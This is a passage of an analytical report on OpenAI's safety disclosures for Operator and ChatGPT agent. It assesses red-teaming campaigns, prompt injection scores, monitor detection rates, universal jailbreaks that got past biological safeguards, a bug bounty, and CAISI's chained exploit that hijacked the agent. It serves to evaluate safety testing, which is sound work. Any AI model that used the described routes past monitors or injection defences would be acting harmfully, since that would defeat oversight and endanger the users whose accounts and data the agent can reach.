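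None of the five attacks tried to steal data, although the card names data theft as one of the two main harms from prompt injection. Its example is an attacker who gets the agent to reveal an API key, which works like a password. To prevent this, OpenAI did not let the agent construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones, since it could leak a key by putting it in an address. This safeguard works even if the model falls for the attack, but the card reports no test of it. OpenAI concluded that the model "performed well on this evaluation" and warned that some real attacks would be more advanced. That claim is properly scoped, but it would have been more useful with a note that the evaluation did not cover theft.

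Web access also complicated the capability tests, because the agent sometimes found published solutions to hacking challenges online. OpenAI reported that the agent solved college-level challenges on a single try 56.8% of the time, or 39% after excluding attempts in which it found hints or answers. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have made the model better at hacking. Deep research was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for hacking, and OpenAI described all such test results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

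### March 2025: Operator's model for developers

On 11 March 2025 OpenAI released the model behind Operator to selected developers through its API and added a section to the Operator card. Developers could now run the model outside a browser, for example on a whole desktop, and write their own system message, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages. This left OpenAI with much less control over how the model was set up than it had in its own product.

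OpenAI acknowledged that this increased the risks. The model succeeded on only 38.1% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, so it was likely to make mistakes outside the browser. Editable system messages made jailbreaks easier. Prompt injections could arrive through more surfaces and do more damage, because the agent might be operating the user's own computer. Developers could also automate spam or fraud on a larger scale.

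The red teaming described in the addendum covers only some of these risks. Developers tested whether they could jailbreak the model, whether it made harmful mistakes outside the browser, and whether it skipped confirmations for sensitive tasks. The addendum doesn't mention testing for prompt injection, even though OpenAI had just described that risk as heightened. OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards "help to mitigate risk" but that mistakes and misuse remained possible, and it advised developers to supervise the agent and run it in an isolated environment. This conclusion is plausible, but the addendum gives no number of testers, hours or attempts, and no success rates, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards help.

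OpenAI carried its prompt injection checks over from Operator to the API. The addendum says they give developers early warning, but not whether they pause the agent, as Operator's monitor did. It gives no new figures for how well the checks work on a desktop, where the screens look different from the web pages and emails an agent sees in a browser.

The capability ratings in the January card also depended partly on the interface. OpenAI had rated Operator Low for biological risk after it succeeded on 1% of a set of laboratory-related tasks. In one task, it found the right page of the Ebola genome in all ten attempts but made errors each time when copying the first 60 letters from the screen. A developer could remove that obstacle by giving the model a tool for copying text. OpenAI had already run its autonomy tests on a full desktop, so those results apply more directly to the API. OpenAI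 doesn't say in the addendum whether it repeated either set of tests.

### May 2025: a new model in the same product

On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, but kept the older model in the API. OpenAI's addendum on o3 Operator (2025) is five pages long and refers readers to the January system card for much of the detail.

| Evidence | GPT-4o version | o3 version |
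|---|---|---|
| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests by mistake | 30% | 13% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Follows injected instructions (31 scenarios) | 23% | 20% |
| Monitor's recall | 99% of 77 attempts | Monitor unchanged, no new figure |
| External red teaming | 48 named people and two firms | None described |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests adapted for computer use, some ratings taken from GPT-4o | Levels taken from o3, with a check on biology |

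OpenAI reran its automated tests and carried over the monitor and most of the capability ratings. It also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found the remaining risk low. Some of this reuse is reasonable, because the monitor looks at screenshots and changing the model behind Operator need not affect how well it detects an attack. But OpenAI called the monitor the primary defence against injection, and the monitor's only published recall figure came from attacks at least four months old.

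The injection result is hard to interpret because the drop from 23% to 20% amounts to about one scenario out of 31. The scenarios were also ones where attacks had succeeded against earlier versions of a different model, which could make a new model look more robust than it is, for the reason OpenAI gave when discussing o3-mini. In its analysis of the later public contest, CAISI found that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weaker models did not often work on robust ones. Attacks collected from Operator's weaker predecessors are therefore an easy test for a stronger model. They can't reveal weaknesses that only the o3 version has, and the addendum doesn't mention anyone looking for those.

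The addendum's comparison on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, appears to be wrong. OpenAI reports 0.97 for the o3 version of Operator and 0.37 for the GPT-4o version. In the January card, however, 0.37 was the score of GPT-4o itself, and Operator scored 0.66. Both figures measured safety against only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks. Against all the jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 0.89 in the deep research card. The o3 version may well be better at resisting jailbreaks, but probably by far less than the addendum's scores imply.

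OpenAI claimed that the o3 version of Operator matched or exceeded the old one on product-specific risks, which is accurate for the tests it reran. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) scored both versions on other prompt injection sets in July 2025, and the o3 version did better. Neither comparison measures how the o3 version would do against attacks written specifically for it.

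## July 2025: what the ChatGPT agent card reported

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with deep research's ability to search and write reports. It also had a terminal and connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Operator and deep research had started with Pro subscribers, but OpenAI offered the new agent to its cheaper Plus and Team plans within days. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the extra tools and wider audience raised the overall risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page says the product is no longer available and directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work.

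OpenAI published the system card on launch day. OpenAI wrote that human red teamers had tested whether a user could get help with a biological weapon and whether a third party could take over the agent with a prompt injection. The card covers the biological testing in several pages, with counts of testers and findings, and the prompt injection testing in one four-sentence paragraph.

### Testing the safeguards against biological misuse

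Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on risks of severe harm, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but earlier models had come close and this one was slightly better, so OpenAI treated it as High. It was the first OpenAI release treated that way. The framework then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so OpenAI needed evidence that its safeguards worked.

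OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to leave actionable detail out of answers about biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also scanned conversations to find users to ban.

For the main jailbreak campaign, OpenAI recruited 16 outside testers, all with a PhD relevant to biosafety and experience of its earlier biological red teaming. They used a pre-deployment version of the web product, with the trained refusals and early versions of the monitoring. Each tester picked a rubric listing weapons-related content and tried to get the agent to produce as much of it as possible. The testers made 179 submissions, of which they judged 110 unsafe. They flagged the other 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including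 25 cases where the agent had refused harmless questions.

Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk, so at least 94 that a specialist had judged unsafe did not. OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the testers were too strict or OpenAI was too lenient. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries sometimes conflict with experts' assessments.

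Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 submissions or decided on review that the content was allowed. The card doesn't give the number in each group, so readers can't tell whether the 16 testers found 16 real vulnerabilities, which would be worrying, or only one, which would be a good result. It also doesn't give the hours they worked, so readers can't work out how much effort a successful attack took. OpenAI did publish the hours for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a later campaign in which 19 testers with biology PhDs reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or roughly one every eight hours.

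FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resilient to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. FAR.AI scoped this conclusion properly, comparing models under similar effort without calling any of them safe. OpenAI also reports that the defences relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that an attacker who defeated the monitoring might defeat the whole system.

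### UK AISI's rounds before the launch

UK AISI had the deepest access of any outside tester. It began testing in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Its testers could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitored the agent. They could also use model versions with some guardrails removed. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it switched off account bans so that they could continue where a real attacker might have lost the account. UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes that OpenAI strengthened between attempts, and the two teams met about once a week.

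UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. It began by testing o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. Testing a predecessor was therefore useful, but the seven attacks are hard to interpret because they exploit weaknesses the agent shared with an older system. The card has no figure for how many other weaknesses came from the agent's new tools.

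OpenAI patched all seven and wrote that it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing. This implies that UK AISI had not yet tested the final fixes when OpenAI published the card. CAISI also had early access, but the card reports no findings from it.

An ordinary attacker would probably have found it harder to get through than the seven attacks suggest, because UK AISI had information and freedom that no attacker would have. In September, OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have led to a ban. UK AISI's own, much shorter statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards,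 and refers readers to OpenAI's post for the rest.

UK AISI also found ways to get harmful content into or out of the product without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone would have missed. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to block them. UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports, but that total covers both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so it can't be compared with the seven attacks in the card.

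Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI released GPT-5 with the same monitoring models. By then UK AISI had found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's defences, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the GPT-5 card. The jailbreak may not have worked on ChatGPT agent, but it suggests that there were more attacks to find than the seven already patched.

### Hours spent with the safeguards off

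OpenAI also had experts test the model's capabilities, using a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. Eight staff from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, took part. Two of them, virologists with six and ten years of laboratory work on dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours on manual red teaming. Separately, seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each on potentially dangerous tasks and scored how well the agent did.

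These hours are easy to confuse with time spent attacking safeguards, because OpenAI calls the virologists' work "red-teaming" too. The expert hours in the card add up to 71 to 85, of which only FAR.AI's 40 were spent trying to get past the safeguards. The virologists also aimed to judge how willing the agent was to answer high-risk questions, which would be odd to measure on a version trained to be willing. The card doesn't explain whether they used another version for that part.

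In a September post, OpenAI gave a much larger figure of more than 5,000 hours spent testing its biological safeguards across three campaigns. The GPT-5 card also gives a total of more than 5,000 hours, from over 400 outside testers, but that total covers all the red teaming of GPT-5, including violent attack planning and prompt injection. If the two figures describe the same work, the September post counted hours spent on other topics as biological testing. OpenAI doesn't say in either document how many of the hours were spent on ChatGPT agent.

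The capability tests gave OpenAI reason to take the safeguards seriously. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The seven specialists thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields. They expected complete beginners to struggle without laboratory skills, partly because the agent still made mistakes that could set back even someone with some experience by months.

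During SecureBio's testing, the agent appeared to change. It had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but at some point it began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions, about human pathogens and molecular biology, then fell below o3's. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this in the card, because readers would otherwise have taken the low scores as a sign of limited ability. But OpenAI doesn't say what caused the change, whether SecureBio repeated the affected tests, or whether other testers were using the agent at the time. It is therefore unclear which configuration the results for those two sets of questions describe.

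### Prompt injection and the argument for secrecy

The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about the two red-teaming efforts.

| | Biological misuse | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 16 people with relevant PhDs, FAR.AI, UK AISI | "Several organizations" in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's own staff |
| Time | FAR.AI: 40 hours over two weeks; UK AISI: four rounds; the 16 testers: no figure | No figure |
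| Version | Pre-deployment web product with early monitoring; UK AISI began on o3 | No details |
| Findings | 16 submissions above the threshold, three partial vulnerabilities, seven universal attacks | No figure |
| Fixes | Seven attacks patched, 16 submissions patched or ruled acceptable | Withheld |

OpenAI said it kept its discussion of prompt injection brief, leaving out "specific attack details and mitigation updates", to avoid helping future attackers. This is a good reason to withhold attack methods. Describing a fix may also reveal what the vulnerability was and where to look for the next one.

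The reason doesn't apply to the number of testers or the hours they worked. Learning that six people spent 200 hours on a product wouldn't help an attacker hide an instruction in an email. OpenAI published figures of this kind for biological misuse, where a successful attack could do far more damage. It had also named 48 testers in the Operator card and reported how many of their injection attempts its monitor had caught.

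A company deciding whether to connect its email to the agent has few ways to judge the risk without figures for testing effort and unfixed problems. Those figures could also show attackers which products have had little testing and confirm that there is something left to find, but attackers can easily test an agent themselves. OpenAI seems not to have been very worried about helping attackers. Three weeks later, the GPT-5 card included a few sentences on outside testing, with no usable attack. Two groups had spent two weeks on prompt injections against ChatGPT's connectors and defences, and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI had deployed some fixes before the release and planned more work on other risks.

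OpenAI gave no reason for leaving the numbers out. One possible explanation is that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to decide formally whether the biological safeguards were sufficient, so it had to write an internal report, which the card summarises. The card describes no such decision for prompt injection. Biologists and AI researchers were also working out what a model report should contain. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

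### What the injection scores cover

The card does include automated tests of prompt injection. The percentages are the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | No figure | No figure |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 89% | 82% |
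| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent has to fetch first, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

ChatGPT agent did better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions. It did slightly worse than the o3 version at resisting data theft, even though it had connectors to people's files and so potentially more to steal. The last row, which OpenAI calls "active data exfiltration", matters most for a product like this, because an agent that will fetch private data puts everything it can reach at risk. A third of the attacks in that test got past the model.

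OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in each test. The three scores in the last row match 7, 8 and 9 out of 12, so that test may have had only 12 cases. If so, ChatGPT agent and the o3 version of Operator differ by one case, and the apparent decline could easily be due to chance. Twelve cases would also be too few to show that the agent was better than the GPT-4o version.

OpenAI states that these scores measure only the model's behaviour, not its full set of defences. A real attack would also have had to get past automated monitors, confirmation requests and network restrictions, so the true success rate was presumably lower than 33%. How much lower is unknown, because the card gives no end-to-end success rate and no detection rate for the injection monitors. The earlier Operator card disclosed more, giving both recall and false alarms for its monitor. OpenAI also gave detection rates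 in the biological part of the ChatGPT agent card, reporting that the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content and the second model caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test.

OpenAI published a score for how often the agent asks for confirmation, but the score comes from tests of the agent's own mistakes. The agent asked before acting 91% of the time, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and practically every time before a payment or a high-stakes message. As with Operator, OpenAI reports no test against prompt injections worded to avoid a confirmation.

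Several other features of the launch configuration limit what the July results can support:

- **Memory.** OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an injection could not steal what ChatGPT had remembered about the user.
- **Terminal.** The terminal could make only simple download requests, for images and certain datasets such as official government statistics. This made it harder to send stolen data out.
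- **Supervision.** On sensitive sites such as email and banking, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.
- **Developer messages.** Outside developers could not write their own system messages, as they could with Operator's model.

OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the limits on memory, the terminal and watch mode. It had good reason to, since each limit makes the agent less useful. But lifting any of them would create a configuration that the July tests had not covered. With memory on, for example, a successful injection could reach information from months of earlier conversations. OpenAI doesn't commit in the card to new red teaming before lifting a limit.

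In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that its mitigations "significantly reduce risk" and that it had trained and tested the agent to resist prompt injections. Both statements are plausible, but readers can't tell from the published scores how large the reduction was. OpenAI also wrote in the post that the agent would actively refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. The card reported a refusal rate of 89% on high-stakes financial tasks, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. The post's most useful advice was probably to turn off connectors when a task doesn't need them, which works however good the other defences are.

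### The claim that users cannot cause severe harm

OpenAI stated its strongest conclusion about biology, writing that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model." The threat model has two pathways, one in which the agent helps novices make or acquire a known biological threat and use it, and another in which it helps experts create, modify and deploy one.

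Because OpenAI named the pathways, critics can examine the scope of its claim. The claim excludes entirely new pathogens, for example. For those, OpenAI relied on a capability test in which experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, found that the model without its safeguards gave no significant help in designing one beyond what existing resources offered. The claim also excludes chemical weapons, even though OpenAI treated the agent as High in both biology and chemistry. OpenAI used biology as the indicator for both because biological threats are potentially more severe.

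Within those pathways, though, no red-teaming campaign could justify the word "cannot". OpenAI next claims in the card that if the model helps with a harmful task and the monitors fail to block the answer, the company will detect the misuse before severe harm results. That claim would be unnecessary if the first were literally true. Later in the card, OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It argues that the risk is small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who look for them may get banned, and OpenAI can fix them quickly.

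On two sets of hard prompts, ChatGPT agent's training alone produced safe answers 87.9% and 96.9% of the time. At the lower rate, about 12% of answers were unsafe, and the monitors had to catch them. Judging by their separate scores, the classifier and the second model would together miss about 20% of dangerous content. If the training and the monitors failed independently, about 2% of the hardest prompts would lead to a dangerous answer reaching the user.

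That estimate is rough. OpenAI measured the layers on different test sets, and the set for the second model included attacks that had fooled an earlier version of that model, which would make its score look worse. But a well-disguised attack might get past both the model and its monitors, and then the layers would protect less than the multiplication suggests. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how often the hard prompts got through the whole system.

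Even 2% would be too high if users could keep trying, so banning accounts matters a lot. OpenAI estimates that an attacker would need to question the agent persistently for weeks or months to cause severe harm, which should leave time to notice. To test this, it ran two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process. Every tester active in those two days was queued for human review, and OpenAI's staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but people paid to ask for weapons-related content are easier to spot than a patient attacker who spreads a few innocent-looking questions over several months and accounts. The card includes no test of that slower approach.

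The claim about quick fixes was partly a promise. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical safety questions. Only vetted applicants could take part, and testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the launch.

### What the novice study can support

OpenAI also measured whether the agent helped beginners. Red teamers without a biosafety background first tried out the method. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in science or engineering subjects other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Participants took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and the other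 with a pre-deployment version of the agent.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

Two strengths of the design are that it compares the agent with a search engine, which a would-be attacker already has, and that it tests the whole product with its safeguards on. The average rose by 5.8 points for abrin and fell by 0.9 points for anthrax, so there is no sign of a dramatic effect.

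OpenAI states that it designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Calculated from the published margins, the standard deviation was about 22 points on the abrin quiz and 26 on the anthrax quiz. The agent would therefore have had to raise average scores by about 13 points on the abrin quiz or 16 on the anthrax quiz for the effect to count as large.

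OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the data gave no support for an effect that large. Showing directly that the effect was smaller requires the reverse test, whose p-values are one minus OpenAI's, or about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The anthrax result is thus fairly strong evidence against a large effect, while the abrin result is right at the conventional limit of significance.

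The results don't rule out a moderate effect on either quiz. Based on the published margins, the 95% range for the agent's effect on scores is a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 for abrin, and a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 for anthrax. A 15-point gain would raise the abrin score by a third compared with the score without the agent. If the true effect had been half the size OpenAI was looking for, an ordinary significance test on groups this small would have missed it about 70% of the time.

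OpenAI is much more cautious about the novice study when reporting its results than when citing it as evidence of low risk. It found that the agent "did not have a large effect" on people's ability to answer the questions "in this experimental setting", and it called the exercise an imperfect proxy for real conditions. In the card's section on remaining risks, OpenAI considers users who ask for slightly more detail each time, or who combine harmless-looking answers from several sessions. It judges this risk low, "as demonstrated by" the study, in which novices "were unable to gain significant uplift".

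The study can't demonstrate that. Participants had an hour for each quiz, so they couldn't gather information over many sessions, while OpenAI's threat model assumes an attacker who persists for weeks or months. They also weren't chosen for skill at jailbreaking, but a real novice might copy a published jailbreak. Readers will probably take "unable to gain significant uplift" to mean that the agent gave no real help, but the abrin result is compatible with a fair amount of help.

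In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI repeated the argument almost word for word as evidence that the same risk was low for GPT-5. That card's safeguard tests do not include a novice study, so the evidence appears to be the July quizzes, which people took with a different model.

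## July to September 2025: how outsiders judged the ChatGPT agent disclosure

About a week after the launch, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the ChatGPT agent card on AI Lab Watch, his blog about AI companies' safety practices. In *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025), he observed that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI had argued that its earlier models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but its case for ChatGPT agent depended on the safeguards working.

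Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had shown its defences against misuse to be "moderately robust", citing the scores for the refusal training and the monitor. He rated OpenAI's work about level with Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other company's. He called the card's paragraph on protecting the model from theft "vacuous". He also thought OpenAI might have needed these safeguards earlier, because o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and OpenAI had never explained why that didn't count as meaningful help.

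Stein-Perlman's main objection to the red-teaming evidence was that OpenAI had since fixed the flaws its testers reported, so readers could no longer tell how much work it would take to find another. The seven universal attacks it patched might have been seven of eight that existed, or seven of several hundred. He thought OpenAI's weakest assumption was that users wouldn't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. He also expected people with banned accounts to open new ones. OpenAI mentions measures against this in the card but reports no test of them.

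Stein-Perlman doesn't consider misuse through a company's own product one of the larger dangers from AI. He worries more about stolen models and models with their own goals. In a follow-up on 27 August, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI had published "decent evidence" that its safeguards were pretty robust, though not a full valid safety case. His assessment seems fair for the biological testing.

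### What would show how hard the next flaw is to find

One way to answer the objection would be to report how long a skilled attacker needs to break the repaired system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this time for two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known attack. Finding one in the later system took more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute doesn't name either system, so readers can't apply the figures to ChatGPT agent.

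Xander Davies, who works on this testing at the institute, calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a team that gives up after 40 hours has established only a minimum. It also varies by subject. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones, so good results on biology don't show that the rest of a product is as well protected.

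A retest by new attackers would help too, because people who have spent weeks on a product tend to try variations on what worked before. If two teams attack the same version without comparing notes, the overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. If each team finds seven flaws and six are the same, the estimate is about eight (7 × 7 ÷ 6). If only one is the same, it is 49. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. For software, the estimate is usually too low, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

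OpenAI offered neither kind of evidence in the card. It only promised further testing by UK AISI and predicted that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. It didn't break down UK AISI's seven attacks by round. A fall from four in the first round to none in the last, for example, would have been much more reassuring than a similar number in each round. FAR.AI's failure to find a complete bypass in 40 hours comes closest to an answer, but it is one team's result, and OpenAI doesn't state whether FAR.AI tested before or after the patches.

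Better evidence arrived three weeks later with GPT-5, which used the same monitoring models. OpenAI reprinted the monitors' July scores in the GPT-5 card without testing them again, but outsiders did attack the new system:

- **Specialists.** Of the 46 potential jailbreaks from biology PhDs, OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for a weapon. It wrote that the monitor would have blocked all three.
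- **A larger group.** On a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, red teamers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors.
- **FAR.AI.** In 80 hours, FAR.AI found a potential way past the monitoring, but the answers it produced were much worse.

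If the monitor missed none of the 60 examples, its true miss rate for such jailbreaks is at most about 5% by the 3/n rule. This is useful information about the monitors, though it comes from a different model with different tools.

FAR.AI described its own result more dramatically in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reporting that it had fully bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability before release. The two accounts leave very different impressions, but they are compatible if the bypass produced poor answers. Stein-Perlman's objection applies here too, because the published result describes a system that OpenAI then changed.

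### The bug bounty

On launch day, OpenAI opened a bug bounty that could bring in new attackers. According to *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the contest covered only ChatGPT agent and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial wins. OpenAI invited some experienced testers and let others apply with a 150-word plan.

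Unlike the pre-launch campaigns, the contest tested the released product and defined success precisely. But the main prize required something harder than a real attacker would need to do. Someone trying to make a weapon could use a different prompt for each question, or build up to a request over a long conversation, so a patient attacker might succeed even if nobody won the $25,000. The contest also didn't cover prompt injection.

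OpenAI made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and it has not announced a result. Later rounds had different rules, so their results wouldn't show how ChatGPT agent had done. OpenAI limited the next round to GPT-5 and required entrants to avoid triggering moderation. By April 2026, the challenge had five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but did not report how the earlier rounds had ended (OpenAI, 2026).

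An unclaimed prize is weak evidence unless readers know how many people tried. Without revealing any prompts, OpenAI could publish the number of participants, their total hours and the highest number of questions any participant got answered. Those figures would have largely answered Stein-Perlman's criticism.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's assessment

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was more favourable. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its technical consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for treating the agent as High capability without waiting for proof. Teran also said the detailed card and extensive outside red teaming gave valuable transparency about capabilities and limitations.

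Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user, and how it would vet people for its planned trusted access programme. That programme would offer approved customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted agent, which would give detailed answers on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses but still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI reports no red teaming of this new configuration in the card, and considers the risk minimal because of its strict vetting.

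Teran and Stein-Perlman disagree less about the evidence than their tone suggests, since both treat resistance to jailbreaks as unsettled. Teran mainly judged whether OpenAI had taken sensible precautions, while Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI had proved that they work. Teran may also have understood the defences slightly differently, writing that OpenAI focused on detecting long patterns of malicious use "instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question". In the card, OpenAI describes blocking dangerous content as its main approach, with account bans as a further layer, which would make resistance to jailbreaks even more important.

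Neither reviewer discussed prompt injection, the risk that the card gave the least information about and that was most likely to affect an ordinary user.

### How VentureBeat misread the card

The day after the launch, the technology news site VentureBeat wrongly reported that the red team consisted of "16 PhD security researchers who were given 40 hours". The 16 testers were biosafety specialists whose hours OpenAI didn't publish, and the 40 hours were the time FAR.AI spent testing. The article contains several other errors of this kind.

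| VentureBeat's account | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| The 16 researchers found seven universal exploits | UK AISI found them |
| The 110 submissions ranged from prompt injections to biology | The campaign concerned biology only |
| OpenAI resolved 16 critical vulnerabilities | OpenAI patched some of the 16 submissions or ruled them acceptable, without saying how many of each |
| Red teaming raised resistance to active data theft from 58% to 67% | The scores belong to two different products, and a third, the o3 version of Operator, scored 75% |

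Later in the article, VentureBeat correctly described the 16 as having biosafety-relevant PhDs and credited UK AISI with the seven attacks, contradicting its earlier account. Most of its mistakes also make OpenAI's security work look better than the disclosure showed. Corporate security chiefs, who were part of the intended audience, could easily conclude that 16 security experts had spent 40 hours trying to hijack the agent. OpenAI had published no number of testers or hours for that kind of attack. The last row of the table presents a possible decline since the o3 version of Operator as an improvement.

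The layout of OpenAI's system card made the main error easier to make. The card described the 16 testers and FAR.AI in successive paragraphs under one heading, UK AISI two headings later, and the prompt injection testers in another part. A table with one row per campaign would have kept them apart. It could have listed the testers and their expertise, the kind of attack, the hours, the version, the findings and whether anyone retested the fixes. A journalist looking up the 16 specialists' hours would have found "not disclosed", with FAR.AI's 40 hours in a different row. The prompt injection row would have been nearly empty, showing readers how little OpenAI had disclosed about that testing.

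### What CAISI found in the released product

On 12 September 2025, eight weeks after the launch, OpenAI published an update on its work with CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI had used early access to learn how the agent was built, then attacked the released product and found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to.

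CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the model, and the full chain worked about half the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once almost 90% of the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts the 50% is based on, how many hours CAISI spent, or whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix.

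These findings don't contradict OpenAI's July claim that its mitigations significantly reduced the risk of prompt injection, since a product can have reduced risk and still contain a serious flaw. But readers could learn little about the security of the whole product from the card's injection scores, which covered only the model's behaviour. Even a better score would not have exposed an ordinary flaw in the software around the model. Testers who examined only the software might have found the flaws and dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. Only testers who attacked the model and the software together could see how serious the flaws were.

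In the card, OpenAI described the outside injection testers as cybersecurity organisations looking for ways to steal data. It didn't mention anyone trying to take over a session or impersonate a user. Perhaps someone tried this and OpenAI left it out, or perhaps a late change to the product introduced the flaws. Either way, if OpenAI had listed the attack goals, readers would have known whether the testing covered the kind of harm CAISI later demonstrated.

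The quick repair, like the one-day update to Operator's monitor, depended on somebody reporting the attack to OpenAI, which a criminal would not do.

In the update, OpenAI also added to the account of UK AISI's biological testing, explaining that some of the institute's reports led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to more training for its classifiers. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks of the monitors both by hand and with automated attacks.

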